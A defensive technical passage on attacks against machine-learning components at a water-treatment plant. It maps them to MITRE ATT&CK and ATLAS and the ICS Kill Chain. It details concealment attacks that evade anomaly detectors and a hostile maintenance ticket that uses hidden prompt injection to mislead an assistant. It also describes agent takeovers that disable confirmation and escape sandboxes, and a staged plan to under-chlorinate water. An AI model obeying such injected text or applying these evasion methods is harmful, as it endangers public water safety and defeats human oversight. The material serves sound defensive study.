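Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five disturbances when they were not concealed, but none when the attacker concealed them. However, the attacker in this test could change every reading, and the researchers simulated the changes instead of intercepting network traffic. The learned method took about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings, while the testbed took a new sample every 10 seconds.

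**Attackers with almost no knowledge.** Two much cruder methods turned out to work even better against many detectors. Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, tested six detectors against attackers who knew neither the process nor the detector. In a shuffled replay, the attacker sends old normal readings in random order. In a stale-data attack, the attacker blocks new readings, and the receiving equipment keeps using the last value it received. Erba's thesis gives the recall for each detector on BATADAL when the attacker could affect all of its inputs:

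| Detector | No concealment | Shuffled replay | Stale data | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| SFIG | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Basic autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Combined detector | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

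The first two detectors each monitored a single pressure sensor, so their low scores without concealment cannot be compared with the rest. PASAD compares recent readings with the signal's usual pattern, and SFIG checks for violations of rules learned from normal data.

Five of the six original detectors failed to detect stale data. A person should easily notice a sensor reading that doesn't change for hours, but these detectors had learned only to check whether each value was abnormal on its own, and none was. The intruder who froze the example plant's tank reading exploited a similar weakness.

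Erba and Tippenhauer built the combined detector in the last row to close these gaps. It has two parts, either of which can raise an alarm. One predicts tank levels from other readings and applies CUSUM to the residuals. The other checks whether a sensor varies much less than it normally does. With this detector, concealed attacks were easier to find than unconcealed ones, and only 1% to 3% of normal readings triggered false alarms. The results come from one simulated network, and the test excluded attackers who knew how the detector worked. Such an attacker could add realistic noise to a false reading and keep the residuals within the CUSUM allowance.

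### Newer detectors and learned controllers

Recent studies disagree on which detector is best. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), a simulated attacker changes the fluoride level in drinking water and falsifies the measurements to match. PASAD detected these attacks more reliably than CUSUM, especially with noisy sensors or an inaccurate model of the process. But in the 2022 experiments, PASAD missed nearly all the shuffled replays, while the autoregressive model with CUSUM detected them about as often as unconcealed attacks. A plant should therefore test a detector against several kinds of concealment before relying on it.

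Detectors can perform very differently even when the attacker isn't trying to evade them. *SRLR* (2025) compares several detectors on a malicious controller in a system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. A recurrent neural network had an F1 score of 0.98, while three detectors based on autoencoders scored 0.85, 0.34 and 0.27. The lowest-scoring detector flagged every attack reading, but only about 16% of the readings it flagged were part of an attack.

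Another approach is to accept that some attacks will go undetected and limit the harm they can do. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) treats the attacker's problem as a trade-off between damage and the risk of detection. In outline, the attacker tries to maximise

expected damage − *λ* × *D*

where *D* measures how far the attacked system's behaviour departs from normal and *λ* is how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. The paper gives a method for finding the worst such attack in real time, even for a nonlinear process. It then treats the controller as the opposing player in a game and calculates control actions that reduce the damage. This could suit a plant whose operators cannot respond to an alarm quickly enough.

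**Learned controllers.** A controller trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, may have no explicit model of the process. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this makes false feedback particularly hard to detect. The controller can choose an action without predicting the next sensor readings, so there may be no residual to test. A plant that uses such a controller should run a separate process model alongside it, even a simple water balance.

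The example plant's dosing model acts as a learned controller in automatic mode. Suppose the river turns muddy and the water needs 2.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre. An intruder holds the cloudiness reading at its clear-water value, so the model sets the dose to 1.6. The chlorine level after treatment then falls. If the model has learned to correct for low chlorine, it raises the dose again, so the intruder also has to falsify the chlorine reading to keep the dose low.

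Urbina and colleagues found a comparable effect in simulations of grid frequency. A controller with integral action, which keeps adjusting for as long as an error remains, brought the frequency back to normal when the attacker controlled an actuator. It gave no lasting protection against a false frequency reading, because it corrected towards the false value. For the dosing model, protecting the chlorine sensor is therefore more important than protecting the cloudiness sensor.

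**Soft sensors and forecasts.** A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity the plant doesn't measure continuously, such as a by-product of chlorination that a laboratory tests once a week. The plant can't compare the estimate with a measurement until the laboratory result arrives, so false inputs could distort it unnoticed for days. Similarly, the plant has to wait a day to compare a forecast of tomorrow's water demand with actual demand. In both cases, it can reduce the risk by checking the inputs against physical limits and comparing the output with a simpler estimate, such as the demand on the same day last week.

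### Late and missing outputs

An output can be correct and still arrive too late to be useful. The system has to collect the readings, queue them, run the model and deliver the result before the process needs it. A tank that fills over two hours allows many minutes for this, but a model that balances loads inside a level 1 controller may have only a fraction of a second.

Short delays can do damage without stopping the process. In an experiment with conveyors and pick-and-place machines, the attacker in *Baiting AI* (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose which commands and sensor reports to delay. A cautious version delayed messages by up to 150 milliseconds and a more aggressive one by up to 400, so that both stayed within the PLC's timing limits. The cautious version was harder to detect and caused moderate extra wear on the machines, with small losses in output and quality. Such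 delays would have little effect on a water plant, so the result matters mostly to factories and other fast processes.

Overloading the server that runs the models would affect the example plant more. Suppose the server can handle 20 requests a second and the plant's own models need two. If an intruder sends another 30 a second, the backlog grows by 12 requests every second. After ten minutes, 7,200 requests are waiting, and a new one waits six minutes. The dosing model then sets doses for water that passed six minutes ago. At 300 cubic metres an hour, 30 cubic metres pass the dosing pump in that time. No error message appears, because every request eventually gets a valid answer.

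The plant can prevent this by stamping each setpoint with the time of the original reading and having the PLC reject any setpoint that is more than, say, two minutes old. The PLC should also switch to its fallback if no valid setpoint arrives. The server should discard old requests and give the plant's own models priority over everything else.

An attacker can also exploit the PLC's simple fallback method, which doses in proportion to flow and ignores cloudiness. An intruder who overloads the server just as the river turns muddy can force the plant to use a ratio that an operator chose for clear water. Switching to the fallback should therefore raise an alarm that prompts the operator to check the ratio.

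An overloaded anomaly detector is harder to notice because operators expect it to be silent most of the time. The detector should send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it has processed recent readings. A heartbeat that shows only that the program is running would not reveal a growing backlog of readings.

### Matching the attacks to ATT&CK and ATLAS

The four questions from the decision rule lead to a pair of entries for most of these attacks:

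| Attack | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| False level reading sent to the PLC or the detector | ICS: Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message; Manipulation of View | Evade AI Model |
| Preparing false readings with a copy of the detector or another model | None | Craft Adversarial Data |
| Blocking readings so that an old value remains | ICS: Block Operational Technology Message: Reporting Message | Evade AI Model |
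| Readings that cause a flood of false alarms | ICS: Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |
| Blocking the detector's alarm on its way to the operator screen | ICS: Alarm Suppression | None |
| False cloudiness reading that leads the dosing model to lower the setpoint | ICS: Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message; Modify Parameter for the result | Evade AI Model |
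| Overloading the server that runs the models | Enterprise: Endpoint Denial of Service | Denial of AI Service |

MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* entry for reporting messages covers false reports that everything is normal and false error reports that distract operators from the real problem. It fits the input side of most attacks on inference. *Manipulation of View* describes the result when operators see a false picture of the process. It doesn't apply to an attack that misleads only the model and leaves the operator screen unchanged.

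Alarm Suppression fits best when the detector raises an alarm and the attacker stops it from reaching anyone. If false readings keep the detector from raising the alarm, Evade AI Model is more precise. Comparing the detector's log with the alarms on the operator screen would expose a blocked alarm but not an evasion, because the detector would have logged no alarm.

An attack that leaves a detector with stale data is easy to misclassify. The intruder blocks messages, which looks like denial of service, but the detector keeps running on old data and reports normal operation. According to MITRE's *Block Operational Technology Message* (2026), blocked reports can hide an attacker's actions and prevent a timely response to a dangerous fault. The matching ATLAS entry is Evade AI Model because the service is still available. A team that files the attack only under Denial of AI Service may check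 whether the detector is running and miss that its inputs are out of date.

Modify Parameter only partly fits the dosing attack, because the intruder changes a sensor reading and the model then changes the setpoint with its own valid permissions. The mapping should record Modify Parameter as a consequence and explain in a note that the model made the change. Otherwise, an analyst may search the logs for an unauthorised setpoint change that never happened.

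MITRE's detection advice works best against false messages from an unexpected source. *Detection of Spoof Reporting Message* (2025) suggests looking for historian entries that replace a device's own values and come from a program other than the usual data collector. The more general *Unauthorized Message* suggests alerts for valid messages from senders that aren't on the approved list. Neither check would catch an intruder who has taken over the data gateway, because the gateway is both the usual collector and an approved sender. To catch that intruder, the plant needs a measurement that doesn't pass through the gateway.

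MITRE also recommends that devices authenticate their messages, which would stop many attackers who sit between two devices. Plants can't assume that the equipment they buy will do this securely. Erba's thesis examined 48 products and software libraries for OPC UA, a widely used industrial protocol that supports authentication. Seven had no security features, and 31 had problems in how they decide which devices to trust or gave users unsafe instructions for doing so. Only ten handled this correctly. Authentication also cannot help if the sensor is compromised, because the sensor would sign the false reading.

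### How output authority changes the impact

The same false cloudiness reading has very different effects depending on how the plant uses the model's output. The table continues the muddy river example, in which the water needs a dose of 2.6 milligrams per litre and the model outputs 1.6. The rows for a model that raises cloudiness alarms and a model that drives a pump directly are hypothetical, because the example plant has neither.

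| Output authority | Effect | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The model recommends 1.6 | An operator who looks at the river or tests a water sample |
| Raise an alarm | A cloudiness alarm stays silent | Any alarm that uses a different sensor |
| Change a setpoint | The PLC accepts 1.6 and lowers the dose | The chlorine reading after treatment, if it is genuine |
| Act directly on equipment | The model slows the dosing pump | The same chlorine reading, but the PLC's limits no longer apply |

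The PLC's limits do not help in the third row because 1.6 is between 1 and 3. The safety instrumented system does not help in any row because it stops the pump only when there is too much chlorine. To guard against this attack, a plant would need a separate low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor.

Human approval is useful, but how useful depends on what the operator can see. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* reviews real incidents and finds that manual intervention has so far prevented contamination. But in advisory mode, the operator may check the recommended dose against the same false cloudiness reading the model used. The screen should show at least one independent measurement next to each recommendation.

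If the dosing model replaces flagged flow readings with the last accepted value, an intruder could also exploit the detector by sending obviously false readings. The detector would correctly flag them, and the dosing model would keep using the old value for as long as the intruder kept the alarm active. The plant can limit this by allowing replacement values for only a few minutes before the PLC switches to a fixed, operator-approved dose.

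## Mapping attacks on language-model assistants and agents

The example plant's anomaly detector and dosing model take numbers as input, so an attacker has to falsify measurements to mislead them. The language-model assistant reads text, which can contain instructions as well as false facts. The plant could let the assistant call tools, which are functions in other software, such as one that edits a work order. The assistant would then be an agent, and an attacker's instruction could lead directly to an action.

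### Prompt injection

MITRE ATLAS (2026) defines prompt injection as crafting input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the attacker's. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the assistant. In indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a document, database or website that the model reads later. A triggered injection takes effect after a particular event or user action and usually targets agents.

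Injection works because the model receives its standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of text. Developers can label the parts, but the model may still follow an instruction in a part labelled as data. A PLC, by contrast, never treats a tank-level reading as a command.

Attackers can also hide the instructions from people. ATLAS lists tiny text, text in the same colour as the background, and encoded text. An Enterprise technique reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes injections written in invisible Unicode characters. The plant's ticketing system could strip those characters from every new ticket, but this would not remove false statements in ordinary words. A false entry such as "sensor reads low after cleaning" contains no instruction but can still lead the assistant to a wrong answer.

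### A hostile maintenance ticket

Suppose the river turns muddy and the chlorine level after treatment falls. The dosing model, in advisory mode, recommends raising the dose from 1.6 to 2.6 milligrams per litre. The day before, an intruder had used a contractor's account to file a ticket about the chlorine sensor. The ticket's visible text describes a routine cleaning, but it also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to blame any low reading on the sensor, cite the ticket and advise against changing the dose.

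The operator asks the assistant why chlorine is low. The assistant finds the ticket because it mentions the sensor, and follows the text hidden in the ticket. If the operator checks the citation, they find the ticket, which appears to support the answer. The operator leaves the dose at 1.6. The intruder has affected the water without sending anything through the plant firewall.

If the assistant could edit work orders, the same ticket could make it close an order to inspect the sensor and add the note "routine test, no fault". The data engineer uses maintenance records to clean the training data, so the false note could also affect the next version of a model. If the assistant could write setpoints, it could lower the dose to 1 milligram per litre, which the PLC would accept. Writing setpoints would require a connection the example plant doesn't have, from level 4 through the firewall to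 the SCADA server.

| Step | ATT&CK | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder files a ticket from the contractor's account | Enterprise: Valid Accounts | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application |
| Assistant follows the hidden text | None | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| False answer persuades the operator to do nothing | ICS: Manipulation of View, as a loose fit | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations |
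| Assistant closes a work order | Enterprise: Stored Data Manipulation | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Assistant writes a low setpoint | ICS: Modify Parameter | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| The new setpoint leaves too little chlorine in the water | ICS: Manipulation of Control | None |

The ICS matrix covers the steps that change the process, while ATLAS covers how the text takes effect. Prompt Infiltration fits because its description includes service desks and ticketing systems. If only staff inside the business network could file tickets, RAG Poisoning would fit better. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input.

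The false advice is the hardest step to map. Manipulation of View fits only loosely, because the operator has a false picture of the process but the screen still shows the correct chlorine level. The ICS tactic Inhibit Response Function describes the attacker's goal well, but its techniques cover interference with equipment and messages, not persuading a person to ignore a correct reading. The mapping should explain these mismatches in a note, or an analyst may look for a tampered screen.

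### Valid credentials and borrowed permissions

When the assistant closes the work order, the ticketing system records a valid account making a permitted change in the correct format. A genuine request from an operator would produce the same log entry. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them, so the intruder does not need to steal the assistant's password.

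If the assistant acts through the operator's account, the log will attribute its actions to the operator. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI a separate identity, which would show that the assistant made a change but not whose text caused it. To trace that text, investigators also need each log entry to include the user's request, the identifiers of the documents the assistant had read, and the exact tool call. They could then look for actions that no user requested.

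A stricter approach is to limit the assistant to what everyone who contributed to the conversation may do. If *P*ₐ is the set of actions open to the assistant, *P*ᵤ the set open to the user, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ the sets open to the authors of the documents it has read, then the assistant may take only the actions in

*P*ₐ ∩ *P*ᵤ ∩ *P*₁ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

If operators are allowed to close work orders but contractors are not, the assistant can no longer close an order after reading a contractor's ticket. The operator can still close it in the ticketing system. This restriction makes the assistant less useful, because most maintenance questions involve contractors' tickets. It also doesn't stop false advice, and it fails if an intruder uses an account with wide permissions.

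The restriction should apply to the rest of the conversation and to anything the assistant saves in memory. A control that checks only the current request fails against the ATLAS technique Delay Execution of LLM Instructions, in which text instructs the model to wait for a later request before acting.

### Agent techniques in ATLAS

Many of the ATLAS entries a plant would need for an agent are recent. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques, dated September 30, 2025 in the ATLAS data. Later additions cover more of what an agent can do with its tools. The table lists some of these entries, with maturity labels from the July 2026 release.

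| Date in ATLAS | Technique | What the attacker does | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants instructions in an agent's memory or a long conversation | Demonstrated |
| September 2025 | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes an agent's instructions, tools or security settings | Demonstrated |
| September 2025 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Sends data out through a tool, such as email | Realized |
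| November 2025 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Searches connected tools for passwords and keys | Demonstrated |
| November 2025 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Deletes data through a tool | Realized |
| January 2026 | AI Agent | Uses the victim's agent for command and control | Demonstrated |
| March 2026 | AI Agent Tool Poisoning | Corrupts a tool's description, code or responses | Realized |

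Zenity argues that security teams must now examine a model's tools, credentials and decisions while it runs, as well as its inputs and outputs. The company sells products for that purpose, but the ticket example supports its argument, because an injected sentence does far more damage through a tool that changes setpoints than through a text reply.

Two techniques are easy to confuse. If an intruder puts false text in the maintenance database and a working search tool returns it, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If the search tool itself alters the results, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning: Runtime Response. Comparing the tool's response with the stored record would expose altered results but not false text in the record.

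**Lateral movement and command and control.** ATLAS has had the Command and Control tactic since April 2024 and Lateral Movement since October 2025, so a team using an old copy may not find them. MITRE D3FEND's *Lateral Movement* page repeats the ATLAS definition, which covers movement towards model registries, training pipelines and AI agents. According to that page, agents often have more permissions than standard user accounts.

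ATLAS Lateral Movement covers movement through an AI environment. It applies if an intruder uses the assistant's credentials to reach the vendor's model store. An analyst still needs an entry from one of the ATT&CK matrices to map movement from the business network to the SCADA server.

Command and control through an AI service is difficult to block by destination. ATLAS cites SesameOp, a backdoor that used OpenAI's Assistants API to relay commands. The example plant's business network has to allow traffic to the assistant's provider, so traffic from malware using the same provider could look legitimate. The joint guidance recommends collecting access logs for AI endpoints and tracking outgoing data by asset and identity. Defenders might see in those logs that a workstation contacted the provider at night, when nobody was using the assistant.

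### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can complete tasks across a user's applications without constant supervision. On February 9, 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four OpenClaw cases, dated from January 25 to February 3. The table matches the main steps in each case to ATLAS techniques.

| Case | What researchers found or did | Main ATLAS techniques |
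|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces | Found hundreds on the internet, read credentials from a configuration file and gained full control of the agent's container through chat | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration; AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Poisoned skill | Hid a malicious prompt in a downloadable add-on, which could then run code on the user's computer | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software; LLM Prompt Injection |
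| One-click takeover | Used a malicious link to change the agent's settings, turn off user confirmation and run commands outside its sandbox | Modify AI Agent Configuration; Escape to Host |
| Control through a webpage | Hid text that made the agent run a script, which planted lasting instructions and fetched new commands from a server | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; AI Agent Context Poisoning; AI Agent |

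MITRE identified seven new techniques and drew the attacks as a graph to find steps that several attacks shared. These steps included direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar (2026) calls them chokepoints in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*. A defender who blocks one may stop several attacks, but MITRE had mitigations for only some chokepoints. Its table lists mitigations for configuration changes and sandbox escapes as "Still Under Investigation".

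As in the one-click case, an attacker can bypass a plant's human approval step by changing the agent's settings, if those settings control whether it asks for confirmation. The ticketing system or SCADA server should enforce approval instead. The approval screen should also show the exact change, such as "dose: 1.6 to 1.0", because a compromised agent could write a misleading summary.

The plant should also add the configuration file and any third-party skills to its ML inventory, and list who can edit the file. In the poisoned-skill case, the attacker exploited API flaws to help create false trust in the skill, which had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a skill is safe.

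Researchers carried out or demonstrated the attacks in the four cases, none of which involved a plant. With so few cases, the most common techniques may partly reflect what researchers chose to test. MITRE treats maturity as a proxy for real-world likelihood, which makes more sense for internet-connected agents than for an assistant at a waterworks.

Two entries in the table in MITRE's February report differ from the July release of ATLAS. The July release uses "Prompt Infiltration" instead of "Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application", and it changes Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation from "demonstrated" to "realized".

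### Evidence and testing

The evidence behind these mappings comes mainly from office software, web services and personal agents. The case closest to physical control is the SafeBreach exercise with lights and boilers in a connected home. Neither the OpenClaw report nor the joint guidance gives a success rate for injection against a language model connected to an industrial controller, a process simulator or plant data. ATLAS labels don't indicate success rates either, since an attack labelled "demonstrated" could work once in a hundred attempts or every time.

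A plant can measure the rate for its own assistant. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's Secure AI project has developed initial scenarios for testing organisations' chatbots against prompt injection, with code that lets testers choose the model. The project planned to release the code publicly and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers. A plant would have to adapt the scenarios to maintenance tickets and run them on a copy of the assistant that is not connected to live equipment.

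For each test, testers should record the task, the tools available, the number of attempts and what counts as success. The assistant might repeat a false explanation in 30 of 100 attempts but close a work order in two, so a single combined rate would hide the difference. Testers also need to repeat each prompt. CISA and its partners note that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different responses.

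A clean result can be less reassuring than it looks. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%:

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

At that rate, a hostile ticket that the assistant reads 50 times would have about a 78% chance of working at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.03)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

The true rate may be much lower, but 100 attempts are too few to show that. Unlike a fixed test set, a real attacker would also change the wording after each failure. The plant should repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model, because the plant's own software may show no sign of the change.

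### How much an assistant should be allowed to do

The joint guidance warns against using language models for safety decisions mainly because they can be unreliable. A model can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer, even when no one is attacking it. Blocking every prompt injection would therefore not make the example plant's assistant fit to decide whether the water is safe.

CISA and its partners still see uses for language models and agents in supporting decisions, automating routine tasks and scheduling maintenance. They suggest error-checking can keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. They also expect vendors to sell increasingly sophisticated devices with AI for engineering and modifying control. The case for wider use depends on whether a check outside the model can catch a bad action before it does harm.

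| Permission | Possible harm in the ticket example | Check outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and tickets | Operator leaves the dose too low | Low-chlorine alarm with its own sensor; manual water test |
| Draft a work order | Draft contains false information | Employee who reviews and submits it |
| Close a work order | Faulty sensor goes unrepaired; bad readings enter training data | Approval in the ticketing system; record of the old version |
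| Change a setpoint | Water receives too little chlorine | PLC limits, which allow 1 milligram per litre |

In the example plant, the assistant can reasonably be allowed to read records and draft work orders, because staff can correct a bad draft before it has any effect. It could also be allowed to close orders for minor jobs, such as replacing a lamp, but not for sensors that feed a model or an alarm. It should not have a setpoint tool. The dosing model already does that job with numerical inputs, and the tool would give anyone who can file a ticket a possible route to the chlorine pump.

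Even a read-only assistant needs careful placement. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no lasting access back into the OT network. The example plant's exported logs fit that design. They also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. In the ticket example, a hand-held chlorine test would have shown the operator that the sensor was working.

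## Placing attacks on machine learning in the ICS Cyber Kill Chain

ATT&CK and ATLAS list what an attacker can do, but not in what order. The ICS Cyber Kill Chain supplies an order, so a security team can judge how far an attack has gone and which steps the team could still interrupt. Many, but not all, attacks on ML components follow that order.

### The two stages

Assante and Lee divide Stage 1 into five phases. In planning, the attacker researches the plant, its staff and its equipment, largely from public sources. In preparation, the attacker chooses targets, builds a weapon such as a document with a hidden exploit, or does both. An attacker who already has a remote-access password may not need a weapon. The cyber intrusion phase covers delivery, the exploit, and either installing malware or misusing tools already on the computer. In management and enablement, the attacker sets up a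 way to control the compromised machines, often with a backup in case defenders find the first. In the last phase, called "sustainment, entrenchment, development and execution," the attacker moves through the network, sends data out and removes traces.

Stage 2 has three phases. In attack development and tuning, the attacker builds a capability for a specific plant. In validation, the attacker tests it on similar or identical equipment. In the ICS attack phase, the attacker delivers the capability, installs it or modifies existing functions, and executes the attack on the process.

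That final phase can combine enabling, initiating and supporting attacks. An enabling attack creates conditions that another step needs. An initiating attack starts the change in the process, for example by altering a setpoint. A supporting attack sustains the change, often by showing operators false readings. At the example plant, corrupting the dosing model can be the initiating attack, because the model can change the chlorine setpoint. Sending the anomaly detector a false tank level through the data gateway is a supporting attack, because it changes nothing in the tank.

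Assante and Lee also list ten objectives, which fall into four groups:

| Target | Objectives | Example with an ML component |
|---|---|---|
| View of the process | Loss, denial or manipulation | False readings keep the anomaly detector silent |
| Control | Loss, denial or manipulation | A corrupted dosing model sets too low a dose |
| Safety | Activation, denial or manipulation | A corrupted dosing model overdoses clear water until the safety system stops the pump |
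| Sensors and instruments | Manipulation | A false cloudiness reading leads the dosing model to lower the dose |

MITRE uses several of the same names in the ICS matrix, where "denial" means a temporary effect. Activation of safety is easy to overlook because a safety system that stops a process appears to have worked correctly. But at the example plant, stopping the dosing pump also leaves the water without new chlorine, so the plant should stop supplying water from that line when the safety system trips.

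The list does not include models as targets. A model's output authority mostly determines which objective an attack on it serves. An attack on the detector affects the operators' view, and an attack on the dosing model in automatic mode affects control.

### Havex and Stuxnet

Havex was malware that collected data from thousands of sites over at least three years. Its operators sent infected emails, compromised ICS vendors' websites and put altered software installers on them. The installers reached deepest into plants because engineers carried them past the firewall. Assante and Lee found no evidence that the operators then attacked a process, so they classify Havex as a successful Stage 1 with no Stage 2.

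An attack can disturb a plant even in Stage 1. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) mentions a reported case from 2014 in which Havex accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown.

Stuxnet completed both stages. The malware reportedly destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which had no network connection to the outside. An infected laptop or USB drive probably carried it in. Early versions may have only gathered information. The attackers then developed and tested a version that could damage the centrifuges, and this version updated older copies on the network.

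### One attack on the example plant

Suppose an attacker wants the example plant to send poorly disinfected water to the town without the operators noticing. Chlorine needs time to work. A tank with a floor area of 200 square metres and a depth of 3 metres holds 600 cubic metres. If 240 cubic metres leave each hour, the water stays for about two and a half hours. At a depth of 1.5 metres, it stays for half as long. The attacker therefore plans to lower both the dose and the tank level. The plant runs its dosing model in automatic mode.

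| Phase | What the attacker needs | ML part touched | What the defender could see | Matching technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Names of staff, suppliers and products | None | Almost nothing | Enterprise: Search Victim-Owned Websites |
| Preparation | A malicious file for the engineer who installs model updates | None | Almost nothing | Enterprise: Develop Capabilities |
| Cyber intrusion | The engineer to open the file | None | A suspicious email or a new program on the workstation | Enterprise: Phishing |
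| Management and enablement | The engineer's login to the application server | The server that hosts both models | Logins at unusual times or from unusual places | Enterprise: Valid Accounts |
| Sustainment, entrenchment, development and execution | Historian data, both model files and the gateway's settings | Training data and model files | Unusual exports; an unfamiliar account reading a model file | ICS: Data from Information Repositories; ATLAS: AI Artifact Collection |
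| Attack development and tuning | A way to make the dosing model choose 1 milligram per litre in muddy water | The attacker's copies | Nothing | ATLAS: Create Proxy AI Model |
| Validation | Past readings from muddy days | The attacker's copies | Nothing | ATLAS: Verify Attack |
| ICS attack: deliver and install | Write access to the application server | The deployed dosing model | A model file whose hash differs from the approved one | ATLAS: Manipulate AI Model |
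| ICS attack: supporting | Control of the data gateway | Live inputs to both models | A level or chlorine measurement that bypasses the gateway | ICS: Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message; ATLAS: Evade AI Model |
| ICS attack: enabling | Access to the SCADA server | None | A logged change in the tank's level setpoint | ICS: Modify Parameter |
| ICS attack: initiating | A muddy river | The dosing model's output | A dose far below what the flow-based method would give | ICS: Manipulation of Control |

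The supporting attack comes before the other two. Green, Krotofil and Abbasi explain in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (2017) that an attacker has to start hiding the effects before manipulating the process, because operators will respond to abnormal plant behavior. Here, the false level keeps the detector from raising an alarm, and the false chlorine reading gives operators no reason to question the low dose.

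The ICS matrix has no tactic for reconnaissance, development or testing, so the table's entries for those steps come from the Enterprise matrix and ATLAS. The closest ATLAS tactic to Stage 2 development is AI Attack Staging. MITRE's *AI Attack Staging* notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it hard to mitigate.

The theft of data and models is the plant's last good chance to notice the attacker before Stage 2. Two of the later rows are marked "nothing" because the attacker is working on another computer, perhaps for months.

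### Does stolen data make Stage 2 cheaper?

Assante and Lee expect development and testing to take a long time. They believe most attackers will develop an attack from stolen data, because only a brazen attacker would experiment on a running plant. To cause a significant physical effect, an attacker may have to buy equipment to test on, and governments can sometimes notice unusual purchases. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on many of the machines involved in enrichment, a process Cary and Cebul describe as costly and laborious.

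A model trained on a plant's own data might replace some of that equipment. The best evidence comes from two water testbeds, SWaT and WADI. In *Learning-Guided Network Fuzzing for Testing Cyber-Physical System Defences*, Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) trained models on several days of historian data to predict how sensor readings would respond to different valve and pump settings. A search program then chose the settings most likely to push a given reading out of its safe range. The researchers needed to know each sensor's normal range but not the control programs or the physics of the process.

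The method reached 27 unsafe states, including overflowing tanks and cut-off supplies. On SWaT, it reached 13 of the 15 states the researchers reported on, while random commands reached five. The most demanding models took about two days to train on one graphics card. Simpler models that predicted a single sensor took 5 to 10 minutes on a laptop.

This is good evidence that historian data can guide an attack, but weaker evidence that an attacker could rehearse one entirely offline. Chen and colleagues sent the chosen commands to the working testbeds and searched again whenever a reading stopped moving towards the unsafe range. If an intruder did that at a real plant, its operators could see the effects of each attempt.

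Data can also increase the number of attacks to try. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports 117,960 attacks generated from water-plant data, compared with 36 that researchers designed by hand. The count does not show how many would cause harm or escape detection.

Some plants also have a digital twin, a virtual copy of the process that uses live and past data. *BALLAST* (2026), a paper on automated defences for control systems, describes how analysts can use an accurate twin to rehearse attacks without touching the plant. An attacker who stole a copy of the twin could do the same. A twin that exchanges data with the running plant may also be a target. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (2022) discusses attackers who exploit updates between the twin and the plant to steer the plant into an insecure state.

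An attacker probably saves the most when the target is an ML component. An attacker who buys the same type of PLC still has to work out how the plant wired and programmed it, whereas a copied model file is the same model the plant runs. Testing on an offline copy may also be hard to detect, according to MITRE's *Verify Attack*. An attacker who cannot copy the file can train a substitute on stolen data (MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts*) or on the model's outputs from repeated queries.

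Green and colleagues criticise the kill chain for presenting attack development as a single step with few details. When they worked through an attack that overfills one tank on a small testbed, no single source gave them all the information they needed. The historian's settings listed data points and their names. To understand the process, they combined such settings with the PLC program, the operator screen's configuration, network traffic and piping diagrams.

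A model trained on historian data would not capture some of what they found. Check valves stopped water from flowing in certain directions, but mechanical parts like these often do not appear in control logic. Another level sensor was wired directly to a remote terminal unit that could alert staff elsewhere. An attacker who had falsified the data on the local operator screen and in the historian would still have had to deal with that sensor. Green and colleagues add that an attacker would have to repeat this work for each plant, even if the plants were of the same kind.

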